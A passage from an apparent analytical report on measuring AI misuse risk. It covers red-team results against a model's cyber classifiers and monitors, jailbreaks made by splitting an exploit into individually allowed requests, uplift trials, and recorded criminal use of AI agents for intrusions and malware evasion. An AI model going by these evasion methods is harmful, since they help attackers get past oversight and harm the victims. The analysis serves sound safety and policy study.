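More attempts at the same ten challenges wouldn't help much, though, because the filters recognised each challenge from its opening prompt and would presumably do so every time. A real attacker would not describe the attack so plainly. Neither Help Net Security nor ETV Bharat mentions any attempt to evade the filters in this run, and Anthropic stated that a similar set of evaluations in June, for Fable 5, involved none. The results are useful for checking that the tiers work as designed when someone asks openly, but they are weak evidence of how the filters would handle an attacker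 who tries to hide what they want.

### What a blocked user still gets

In the June evaluations, Anthropic also ran Fable 5 in a mode that blocks flagged requests. When customers use Fable 5, Opus 4.8 answers flagged requests instead, unless its own safeguards block them too. The relevant comparison for customers is therefore between the two models.

Falling back to Opus 4.8 removes most of Mythos 5's advantage in writing exploits, but makes little difference in reproducing known flaws. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 compares the unguarded Mythos 5 with Opus 4.8 on several cyber tests. Given known crashes in an old version of Firefox, Mythos 5 wrote a full working exploit in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. On a benchmark for reproducing known flaws from a short description, Mythos 5 scored 83.8% and Opus 4.8 scored 78.1%.

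The filters can also take time to react. On ExploitBench, a benchmark in which models build exploits for the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300. Some of the work done before a run is flagged may be useful to an attacker even if the exploit is unfinished.

### Paying people to break the safeguards

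Fable 5's cyber safeguards work in two stages. A small detector called a probe monitors the model's internal activity on all traffic and sends anything suspicious to a separate language model trained as a classifier. The system uses both results to decide whether to block the conversation. Anthropic expected these safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts.

To test its safeguards, Anthropic wrote a set of realistic attack tasks, such as exploiting a flaw or building ransomware. It made them easy enough that its older models Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete them, so that a failure would be due to the safeguards rather than a lack of skill. Testers looked for universal and task-specific jailbreaks.

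| Tester | What they attacked | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty with Gray Swan, a security testing company | Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two task-specific jailbreaks, none universal |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | None |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting an earlier approach, about five more on a published technique | One Firefox exploit, several simpler tasks, nothing universal |
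| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours on one ransomware task | None |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5's launch safeguards | 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques | No harmful answers to single requests |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of short tasks completed |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Fable 5's launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single attack questions, some multi-step work, no reliable completion of long tasks |

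The best-known of these figures is the bug bounty's 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak. Anthropic presented it in the launch announcement as a test of Fable 5's classifiers. According to the system card, people spent those hours in the public competition, attacking Opus 4.8 behind the same classifier and a slightly different probe. The private competition on Fable 5 itself was much smaller, partly because Anthropic required participants to verify their identity.

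The 1,000 hours are also Anthropic's estimate. They average 36 seconds for each of the 100,000 attempts, so a large share of the attempts must have been quick. Participants had no API access, so they couldn't heavily automate their attacks, and they couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Real attackers can do both. Anthropic lists all of these as limits on its confidence.

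The unnamed partner got no harmful answers to single requests, with or without the 30 public techniques, while AISI's experts got some within a few hours, most likely because they developed a new technique. Developers can train their classifiers on public techniques, so a test that relies on them shows that the safeguards stop copied methods. That result is useful because most amateurs would probably depend on copied methods, but it doesn't show how well the safeguards would work against someone who invents a new one.

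AISI's result is the most informative of these because its experts tested the launch version as they saw fit. After two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of malicious work, but they could not reliably get it to complete a long malicious task. They were still working on this when Fable 5 went on sale. AISI cautioned that it had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test in a short time, so the time it took does not show how Fable 5 compares with other models.

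### The automated attacker

Anthropic built its automated attacker from a version of Opus 4.7 trained to be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests. The attacker can use the target model for up to 400 turns and can restart or go back when a filter blocks it. It completed 73% of the tasks against Opus 4.7 with its ordinary safeguards, 57% against Opus 4.8, and 5% against Fable 5.

Opus 4.8 was still on sale, so an attacker who wanted help with one of these tasks could have used it and had a 57% chance of getting it. Despite the apparent elevenfold improvement on Opus 4.8, Fable 5's safeguards didn't lower the existing risk on these tasks, though they kept the newer model from adding to it. They matter more for harder work, such as writing full Firefox exploits, where Fable's underlying model is far ahead. The test excludes that work because Anthropic wanted tasks that older models could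 do. In June Anthropic reported that it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on more complex and realistic tasks in its production system.

Anthropic repeated the test for Fable 5.1, which it released in September. It added seven tasks, removed two and tightened the isolation of the test machines, and it ran each model eight times. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Fable 5.1 was about as resistant as Fable 5.

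### How long experts need

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has the longest public record of attempts to defeat safeguards across several companies' models. It found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but the time an expert needs to find one has risen steeply for some models and some kinds of request. The time needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two leading models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes a rise from minutes to several hours. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, gave the times as 10 minutes and 7 hours, a factor of 42.

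The increase didn't extend to everything. Davies reported that jailbreaks for biological misuse took about 5 hours, against 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. He also found almost no relationship between models' general ability and their resistance to jailbreaks, with ability accounting for about 10% of the variation (R² = 0.097). Models resist jailbreaks in the areas where developers have worked on safeguards, not simply because they are more capable, and developers seem to have put much more work into biology than into most other areas.

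These hours measure how long a skilled person takes to find the first method that works, and anyone who copies that method avoids the work. A safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to break would keep out nearly all novices acting alone, but a professional could break it in a day and might publish the method.

The 2025 figures are for biology and the Fable 5 tests were for cybersecurity, so they don't form a single trend. They do suggest that the main difficulty is now in getting a model to carry out a long attack. AISI still got Fable 5 to answer single questions within a few hours, about the time its experts had needed for a well-defended model in 2025, but getting it to complete a long attack from start to finish was much harder. Anthropic had weighted its classifiers' training data towards long tasks, in which a model works through many steps by itself, because it considers them the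 main route to large-scale misuse.

### Requests split into harmless pieces

Later tests of Fable 5.1 found a problem that a better classifier may not solve. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce exploits for publicly documented flaws. It found no universal jailbreak and never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but it reported 11 possible breaks across four tasks.

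Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that one of the 11 sessions was ordinary repair work, which its policy allows. In the other ten, the testers had split the task into requests that the policy allows individually. Six of those ten sessions produced no working exploit. In the other four, the testers got a working exploit but needed a second, less capable model for the critical steps. Fable 5.1 did a larger share of the work in one of these four, which targeted Log4Shell, a well-known 2021 flaw.

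Testers used Fable 5.1 to build an exploit four times without making a request that broke the rules. The safeguards therefore failed if they are meant to stop attackers from building exploits with the model, though not if they are meant only to block requests that break the rules. Anthropic argues that little was lost, because it expects less capable models to get comparable results without Fable's help. This claim about marginal risk would be easy to test by giving a weaker model the same tasks, with the same testers and hours, and counting the exploits. Anthropic offers no such comparison.

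Split requests also undermine Redwood Research's argument that even a mediocre monitor would catch nearly every attacker who needs 100 requests. That argument assumed that each harmful request looks suspicious enough to have a 5% chance of review. If each piece looks exactly like normal traffic, its chance of review falls to 0.1%, the same as for any other request. The chance of at least one review over 100 requests is then 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%, and a reviewer who read a piece would see nothing wrong with it.

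Developers can respond by judging requests together. In its work on Fable 5's safeguards, 10a Labs noticed that the classifiers reacted to the overall pattern of an attack once enough of it had appeared in one place. Anthropic can also search its 30 days of stored traffic for such patterns. But this works only to the extent that the developer can link related requests. That is harder when someone uses several accounts, and a company can't see requests sent to a competitor's model.

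Verified identity could help here by letting a developer link several accounts to one person or organisation, an effect that none of these tests measures. With anonymous accounts, the developer has to infer the link from payment details or behaviour. But identity checks do nothing about pieces that an attacker sends to another company or to an open-weight model running on their own computer.

The method takes skill. The testers at Trajectory Labs were professionals, and Anthropic notes that all their successes took a lot of manual work and applied only to the specific task. Somebody who can split an exploit into harmless parts and put them back together already understands a good deal about exploits. The safeguards on Fable 5.1 are probably a much stronger barrier for a novice than those four sessions suggest.

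Other testers had less success. 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 prompts against Fable 5.1 and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan used an automated attacker on 24 pieces of code with known flaws and got no working exploit. Gray Swan also asked 200 harmful or dual-use questions in conversation and got useful information on two, both dual-use.

### Who runs the tests, and who decides what counts

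Anthropic published nearly all of these results, and it also wrote many of the tasks, hired most of the testers and judged whether reported breaks were real. Its reasons for reclassifying the 11 candidates from Trajectory Labs are plausible, and it published enough detail for readers to reach a different conclusion. A different judge could still have reported ten partial breaks and four exploits where Anthropic reported no jailbreak of the model.

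The rules also change between versions. Fable 5.1 lets any user search source code for vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 often blocked. Anthropic made the change because defenders usually have the source code and attackers usually don't, and the new model still blocks the same search in compiled programs. It also flags much less defensive coding work. These changes help honest users, but they mean that jailbreak counts from June and September aren't quite comparable, since some of what a tester might have reported in June is now permitted. Anthropic has also begun to grade jailbreaks by severity. It found none for Fable 5.1 that it considered critical, which doesn't rule out less severe ones.

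Outside reviewers can check some of this from the documents. The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared the Fable 5 card with earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* aimed to assess how transparent and verifiable the reporting is, not to evaluate the models directly. Checking a developer's numbers requires access to the model and its safeguards, which AISI had.

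### From a few testers to the whole public

A finding of no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours is compatible with a rate of up to about one every 330 hours, by the same reasoning that makes 0 out of 50 compatible with 6%. Suppose that after a launch 5,000 curious people each spend two hours trying to break a model. At that rate, they would find about 30 universal jailbreaks in their combined 10,000 hours. The true rate may be far lower, or zero. But the bounty involved too few hours to rule out a rate that would cause trouble within weeks of a public release, when people also pool what they find. For the 74 hours that Trajectory Labs spent on Fable 5.1, the corresponding limit is one every 25 hours.

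An hour of a professional tester's work is worth many hours of a curious customer's, but the public includes a few people who are better than most hired testers and have months to spend. Real attackers also have a financial motive that a bounty may not match.

In some ways, attackers face more obstacles in real use than in tests. The automated attacker carried on after every block, while a real user who triggers hundreds of blocks may lose the account and have to open another. Tests of the filters alone don't include this delay or anything Anthropic finds later in its stored traffic. The developer can also fix a weakness once it is known, and Anthropic has promised to quickly fix any universal jailbreak that becomes public. A test before launch measures the safeguards at only one point in time, but the risk over a year depends on how often they fail and how long each failure lasts.

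### From a benchmark to an attack

Opus 5.5's 67.6% success rate without safeguards is also an uncertain guide to real attacks, because it comes from ten designed challenges, while a real company has people who notice and respond. AISI points out that many cyber tests measure single skills, while real attacks chain dozens of steps across many machines. AISI's test of a longer attack, The Last Ones, simulates a company network and has 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimated that it would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it.

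In AISI's tests for the Fable 5 launch, Mythos 5 without safeguards finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. No model had finished a similar network with basic defences added, such as antivirus software on every machine, although Mythos 5 often reached step 21 of 23. AISI concluded that the model could attack small company networks with weak security once it was inside. Even the harder network had no active defenders, so nobody acted on the alarms it recorded.

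These simulations leave out difficulties that real attackers face, but in some ways they are also harder than real attacks. AISI expects larger computing budgets to improve the results. A model in a simulation has to attack the network it is given, but a criminal can try many companies and pursue one with outdated software. A person working with the model can also step in where it gets stuck.

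## Trials of how much a model helps one user

A benchmark measures what a model can do by itself, but a would-be attacker using the model still has to ask useful questions, notice wrong answers and do the physical or technical work. To measure how much a model helps such a person, researchers run randomised uplift trials. They recruit people of similar skill and randomly assign each to work with an AI model or with ordinary tools such as a search engine. Both groups attempt the same task, usually a harmless stand-in for a dangerous one, and the researchers score how far each person gets.

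The difference between the groups is an estimate of uplift, the last term in the formula for added successes. A trial does not directly measure the number of users or the share who would attack anyone.

### Novices in a real laboratory

The largest trial of this kind in biology took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They gave 77 people access to the internet and to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, such as Claude Opus 4 and o3. The other 76 had internet access but no AI.

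Every participant had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They got safety training and a short statement of each goal, but no protocols and no teacher. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Together, these resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who scored the samples did not know which group each sample came from. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial is closer to a test of unrestricted access than of a public release with safeguards.

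Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, against five without it (6.6%).

| Outcome | Difference in success rate, AI minus internet only | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | −1.4 points | −9.9 to +6.9 |
| Measuring small volumes (preliminary task) | +4.2 points | −8.6 to +16.9 |
| Cell culture (core) | +13.6 points | −1.8 to +28.1 |
| DNA assembly (core) | −2.8 points | −14.9 to +9.2 |
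| Virus production (core) | +6.3 points | −5.2 to +17.8 |
| Measuring RNA | +3.8 points | −5.6 to +13.4 |

Every interval includes zero. The strongest sign of help was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, and the AI group did so about six days sooner. The gap in cell culture was statistically significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, but Hong and colleagues didn't correct for testing several tasks, so this result is weaker evidence than it would be if cell culture had been the only task.

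The AI group also got further through the work. For 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group reached the step. After the trial, they fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The same model put the ratio for the full core sequence at 1.32, even though fewer people finished it in the AI group than in the other group, because the estimate also draws on results from the other tasks. Combining the tasks this way is reasonable if AI helps about equally with all of them, but the DNA assembly result gives some reason to doubt that.

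The main problem is that only nine participants succeeded, so two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead of the group without AI. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The result still surprised people. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists before the results were known, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 27% would finish with AI and 12% without. Virologists' forecasts were furthest off, at 40% with AI and 30% without.

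An earlier pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, 2025), had at most ten participants, too few to add much evidence.

### Large gains on paper

Trials of computer-based tasks have found much larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on biology questions and coding problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to several 2025 models raised their accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. On a test of troubleshooting in virology, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without. Experts with the internet but no AI scored 22.2%.

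Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. Their accuracy was 17% with AI and 5% without, or about 3.4 times as high. The design is also weaker than the laboratory trial's. Ten people without a science background answered most of the questions, alternating between AI and no AI in a fixed order rather than at random. Another 47 people with programming experience did the coding tasks, which were randomised.

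Even so, design flaws alone are unlikely to explain a gain this large, and trials with experts have also found gains. Anthropic reported that, in a trial on planning virology work, trained biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 scored nearly twice as high as those with only the internet.

Results from written tests and laboratory trials can differ partly because experts write test questions that already contain the relevant facts, while a novice in a laboratory has to work out what to ask. The novice also needs steady hands and clean technique to carry out a correct answer, which a written test doesn't measure. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video shows the movements.

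Wrong answers also do more harm in lab work. One of the trial's researchers said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models' answers often "looked plausible but were wrong". In the DNA assembly task, models frequently recommended incorrect sequences and materials. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the research organisation RAND also found frequent bad advice when they analysed the transcripts, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. Bad advice was therefore an obstacle alongside the lack of hands-on skill, and more accurate models could reduce it.

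The measured benefit also depends on what the comparison group is given. Zhang and colleagues found no gain on one long virology task, where people with AI scored 53.4% and people without it scored 58.2%. Both groups had received the key published paper, which probably removed much of the advantage of having a model to find it.

### Trials in cybersecurity

The best-designed trial of hacking found that AI models helped little, although hackers work on a computer and one might expect results closer to those of the paper trials. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which ran at RAND for the UK's AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. The researchers gave about half of the 157 participants AI models of the GPT-5 generation and asked everyone to complete three simulated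 attacks from start to finish.

The differences in completion were generally not statistically significant. On the easiest attack, AI raised novices' completion rate by 18 percentage points and technically skilled participants' by 5. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI, so the completion rates can't show whether AI helped people get closer. The laboratory trial had the same problem. Novices gained most on the first questions, and Aguirre and colleagues think AI helped them get started more than it helped them finish.

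That null result was soon out of date. RAND gave the same challenges to AI agents running on Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The operators used simple prompts that needed no real security knowledge. This wasn't a trial, since nobody worked without AI for comparison. But by April 2026, anyone who could install a publicly sold tool could carry out attacks that had defeated people using 2025 chatbots.

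In a hacking competition, too, the 120 teams using AI agents completed challenges at a significantly higher rate than the 958 human-only teams, according to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*. Teams chose whether to use AI, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the teams themselves.

Biology trials face the same timing problem. Four new frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was running, according to a post by one of the trial's co-authors, published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The post proposes running such trials about twice a year. That schedule suits API access, because a developer can tighten safeguards after a bad result, but it does not suit published weights.

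### Multiplying a small effect

The laboratory trial found no significant difference, but its results are compatible with AI raising a novice's chance of completing the core tasks by as much as 6.9 percentage points. If the true increase were that large, 1,000 similar people who made the same effort would produce 69 more completions. The vetted group in the worked example had an expected 0.1 would-be attackers, so the same increase would produce about 0.007 additional completions.

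A completion in this trial falls far short of an attack, because participants were given a working laboratory and did the tasks separately. If 1 in 100 completions led to a real attack (an invented figure), the 69 completions would become about 0.7 attacks. At the lower end of the interval, there would be 99 fewer completions, so the trial doesn't show that scale is dangerous either. The range of possible effects hardly matters for a few users but could matter a great deal for thousands.

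A larger trial could narrow the range, but only to a limited extent. With a success rate of about 6% and no true difference between the groups, reducing the margin of error to one percentage point would take about 4,300 people in each group. That margin would still allow for ten extra completions per 1,000 people. Reducing it to one extra completion per 1,000 would take about 430,000 people in each group.

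Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to estimate the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. The median estimate was 0.3%, and it rose to 0.7% when the forecasters imagined a repeat trial in which 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without it. A fivefold gain in the laboratory roughly doubled the estimated risk, which suggests that the forecasters expect other obstacles to stop many people who have the skills.

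### Volunteers and attackers

Multiplying the upper end of the interval by 1,000 would probably exaggerate the risk, because it assumes that would-be attackers behave like the volunteers. The volunteers got hourly pay and a bonus for finishing, and those who didn't drop out worked for more than 140 hours. Many people who ask a chatbot about a dangerous virus would presumably give up much sooner or never find a laboratory.

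A few attackers could also do much better than the volunteers. The trial barred participants from studying the tasks between sessions or asking anyone for advice, and it ended after eight weeks. A determined person could spend a year, hire help and learn which model to trust for which question. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, although pictures of a failed experiment might have helped them troubleshoot. METR warns that trials may underestimate a model's capabilities because people are slow to learn to use AI well, and because useful tools built on a model can appear months after its release.

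An average can hide the few people whom AI helps a great deal. Suppose that AI did nothing for 99% of novices but raised the chance of success by 50 percentage points for the remaining 1%. The average gain would be half a point, far too small for any of these trials to detect, and a group of 77 would have only a 54% chance of including even one person from that 1%. If the people who seek out a model for an attack came mostly from that 1%, the average would be almost useless for estimating how much AI helps them.

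Hong and colleagues found no evidence that people gained more or less from the model depending on their reasoning ability or prior experience. They could check this only for cell culture, because too few people succeeded at the harder tasks, and the trial was too small to detect any but large differences. None of the laboratory trials here tested trained biologists, who may be closer to being able to do serious harm. According to METR's post, trials with experts would probably be harder to run, partly because experts are harder to recruit.

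### Guarded and vetted access

None of these trials compared a guarded public model with the version available to vetted users. Hong and colleagues turned off the classifiers for everyone who had AI. Zhang and colleagues and Aguirre and colleagues tested models that sometimes refused, but neither gave another group the same models without safeguards.

The trials offer some evidence on refusals. In the RAND trial, half of the people with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. That slowed them down, but the trial doesn't show how much further they would have got without refusals. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards, and conclude that safeguards hardly reduce misuse. That goes too far, because the participants were answering test questions, most of which a filter would have little reason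 to block. Not mentioning a difficulty also doesn't show that they tried to get dangerous help and succeeded.

The missing trial would need three groups: one with ordinary tools, one with a guarded model and one with the same model unguarded. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos would suit it well, since they differ only in their safeguards. METR's post says adding another model is straightforward once a team has recruited its participants, but each new group needs more people. Reliably distinguishing a 10% success rate from a 20% one takes about 200 people per group, or 600 in all, roughly four times as many as either of the two largest trials had.

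## Misuse recorded on commercial services

Developers' threat reports describe people who were breaking into networks or running frauds, whereas participants in a trial are volunteers who mean no harm. The reports are therefore better evidence than trials of who misuses a public model, how those people get accounts and what they use the model for. They are weaker evidence of uplift, the extra ability a model gives its user, because nobody observed the same criminals working without AI. Anthropic's judgment that one hacker did the work of a team, for example, is an investigator's estimate made without a comparison group.

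### Break-ins with help from a public model

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a suspected state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to spy on governments and critical infrastructure in several countries. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compared this group with the other attackers among 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The group used 30 techniques from a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. The median account used 16, but several accounts that Anthropic rated low-risk used more than 30. The group stood out because its members had built a system in which the agent scanned networks, broke in, collected passwords and moved from machine to machine, choosing most of its own next steps. People set the overall direction and handled the final removal of data.

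Within a year this way of working had spread to criminals and lone activists. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In one, a Russian-speaking group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components. Its AI agents tested the group's malware against security products and rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it. According to Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, Anthropic links the activity to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western intelligence agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

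In the spring of 2026, a single French-speaking activist ran an operation nearly as broad, tracking 42 organisations, mostly connected with European politics, and breaking into at least 14 of them. The stolen data included records of party donors and members. The activist combined it with older stolen data and set up a service where anyone could look up supporters of a political movement by name.

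The most recent break-ins came to light in autumn 2026. CyberCartel, a criminal group active since at least 2012, used Claude, SpaceX's Grok and an agent from the Chinese company Moonshot against Latin American banks and payment apps, according to Tom's Hardware's *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks*. Straiker, a security start-up, discovered the campaign and alerted Anthropic and SpaceX. If one model refused a request, the attackers tried another, and if that refused too they used ready-made attack code, so refusals slowed the attack but didn't stop it. The group targeted 400 institutions, according to Business Today's *AI agents powered by Claude, Grok, Kimi allegedly target 400 banks*, but Straiker's findings don't show a successful breach at each.

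### How attackers get accounts

Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran, and its rules forbid hacking everywhere. Neither restriction kept these people out. Many hid their location by sending their traffic through servers in a permitted country. Tom's Hardware reported in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank* that the Russian users OpenAI banned had also hidden their location, using VPNs.

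Others opened accounts under invented identities, often paying with stolen or fake cards. Resellers do this in bulk and sell the access to people the developer wouldn't serve. Some resellers also defraud their customers. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised cheap Claude access, secretly supplied a different model, stole its customers' Claude logins and sold them to other resellers.

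The third source is theft from paying customers. A program logs in to a model with an API key, which works like a long password, and companies accidentally leave these keys in published code and mobile apps. A thief with a stolen key can use the model for free and hide their identity, because the activity appears under the owner's name. Anthropic says that in the cases it investigated, the thieves took keys from customers and never got into Anthropic's own systems.

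| User | Way in | Recorded use |
|---|---|---|
| French-speaking activist | Keys stolen from customers | One month, entirely on stolen keys |
| Affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion gang | Key stolen from a victim | About three weeks on one key |
| Researcher working on bird flu | Privacy email service, US server to hide location | Several weeks, thousands of messages |
| Platform serving dozens of life scientists | Resellers, invented accounts, a service that kept no records | Back within days of a ban |
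| Alibaba, the Chinese technology company | Two pools of false accounts | Over 151 million exchanges, May to July 2026 |

The ban on the life-science platform delayed its operator by only a few days, although Clymer and colleagues count on the delay that bans cause. Within weeks the operator was using consumer subscriptions under new names. The platform had also reached Claude through a service exempt from data retention, so Anthropic had no stored text to search. Some Mythos 5.2 customers still have a similar exemption.

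### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

Distillation, or copying a model by training another on its answers, is the largest recorded test of whether a service with open sign-up can keep anyone out. Since February 2026, Anthropic has attributed distillation campaigns to seven AI laboratories in China, where it offers no service. In September, three US security agencies made a similar accusation against six Chinese companies, The Next Web reported.

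Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Moonshot was much harder to spot by volume. Over ten days it passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude through a network of 5,380 accounts. If spread evenly, that is about six requests per account per day, which looks like ordinary use. Anthropic therefore looks for signs that many accounts belong to the same organisation, but those signs may appear only after a good deal of traffic.

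The formula for added successes leaves out the effect of this copying, which also matters to the choice between broad and vetted access. In its own research, Anthropic found that a model trained on a stronger model's answers can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the answers hardly touch those subjects. If the copying laboratory then publishes the resulting model's weights, as DeepSeek has done with some models, people who never had an Anthropic account can benefit from Anthropic's public release without its safeguards.

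Anthropic had seen no attempts to copy Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public can't use. Zhipu, a Chinese laboratory, tried to copy the cyber abilities of Fable, the public version with safeguards. It gave up and switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model because its staff thought their safeguards were weaker. Vetting and strong filters both seem to have deterred copying, but one laboratory's change of plan is weak evidence.

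These attributions are Anthropic's own, and the companies it accuses are its competitors. Google (2026) independently reported in February that private companies around the world frequently try to extract its models, so the practice isn't confined to China.

### What the ban counts measure

Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans in each half-year. It reported 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and 11.4 million for the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

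| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

The nearly eightfold rise in bans between the last two periods doesn't mean that misuse rose as much. In August 2025 Anthropic described the figure as enforcement of its usage policy. By January 2026 it also listed breaches of its terms of service and its rules on supported regions, so the total now includes people banned only for logging in from an unsupported region. Anthropic doesn't break the number down. The copying campaigns explain very little of it, since those with a stated number of accounts add up to roughly 12,000, about 0.1% of 11.4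 million.

Calculating a ban rate requires the number of users, and the available figures are poor. EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* forecast that 5.4% of US internet users would use Claude weekly in 2026. Assuming about 300 million US internet users, that is 16 million people. In half a year, Anthropic banned a number of accounts equal to more than two-thirds of that figure. Even if Claude has several times as many users worldwide, that is far too many bans to be explained by real customers breaking the rules, so people must have opened most of the banned accounts in bulk.

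The 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues studied are more relevant to cyber risk. Against 16 million users, they come to about 1 in 20,000, half the invented share of 1 in 10,000 in the worked example. This is only weak support for the invented figure. Counting only banned accounts with enough detail to analyse makes the rate too low, while leaving users in other countries out of the 16 million makes it too high. One person can also hold several accounts. The true share could easily be ten times higher or lower, which is enough to change which release looks riskier.

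Bans also harm honest users. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans on appeal in the first half of 2026, and the share of appeals that succeeded more than tripled. Only about 3.5% of banned users appealed, so some people with a good case probably left without appealing.

### Misuse that nobody counts

The number of campaigns that developers describe is certainly too low, although bans overstate misuse in some ways. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) put the company's total at over 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, about two a month. Anthropic calls its September cases the most notable and novel it has found, not typical ones, and Martin notes that it gave no broader figures on the scale of misuse. OpenAI didn't disclose how many Russian and Iranian accounts it banned in October 2026, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most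 complex' influence operation*.

A developer sees only the part of an operation that runs on its own model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observes that attackers may use different companies' models at different stages. People using stolen API keys hide in their victims' normal traffic, and a no-retention service keeps no record of customers' work to review later.

Outsiders regularly find misuse that the developer apparently missed. Straiker found CyberCartel, and a tip from investigators led Anthropic to a Russian operator who was writing propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. According to kv.by's *ИИ поставил кибератаки на конвейер*, the security company CrowdStrike described four more campaigns between May and August 2026, all of which got past the safeguards on commercial models.

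These outside discoveries could give a rough estimate of how much misuse goes undetected. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching and marking some animals, then checking how many animals in a second catch are already marked. As an invented example, suppose a developer had found 100 campaigns, and security firms then found ten by other means, about five of which the developer already knew about. The developer would be catching about half of all campaigns, and the total would be around 200. This method underestimates the total if some campaigns are hard for everybody to detect. Developers could publish the overlap without naming anyone.

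Misuse of downloadable models leaves no comparable record. Anthropic learned that a Chinese military researcher was running a model on a private network only because the researcher was also using Claude to build software for planning attacks on air defences. A cell in Yemen that used Claude for missile guidance code had already built simulation tools that worked offline. Counting published cases would make closed services look like the main source of misuse because only their operators keep logs.

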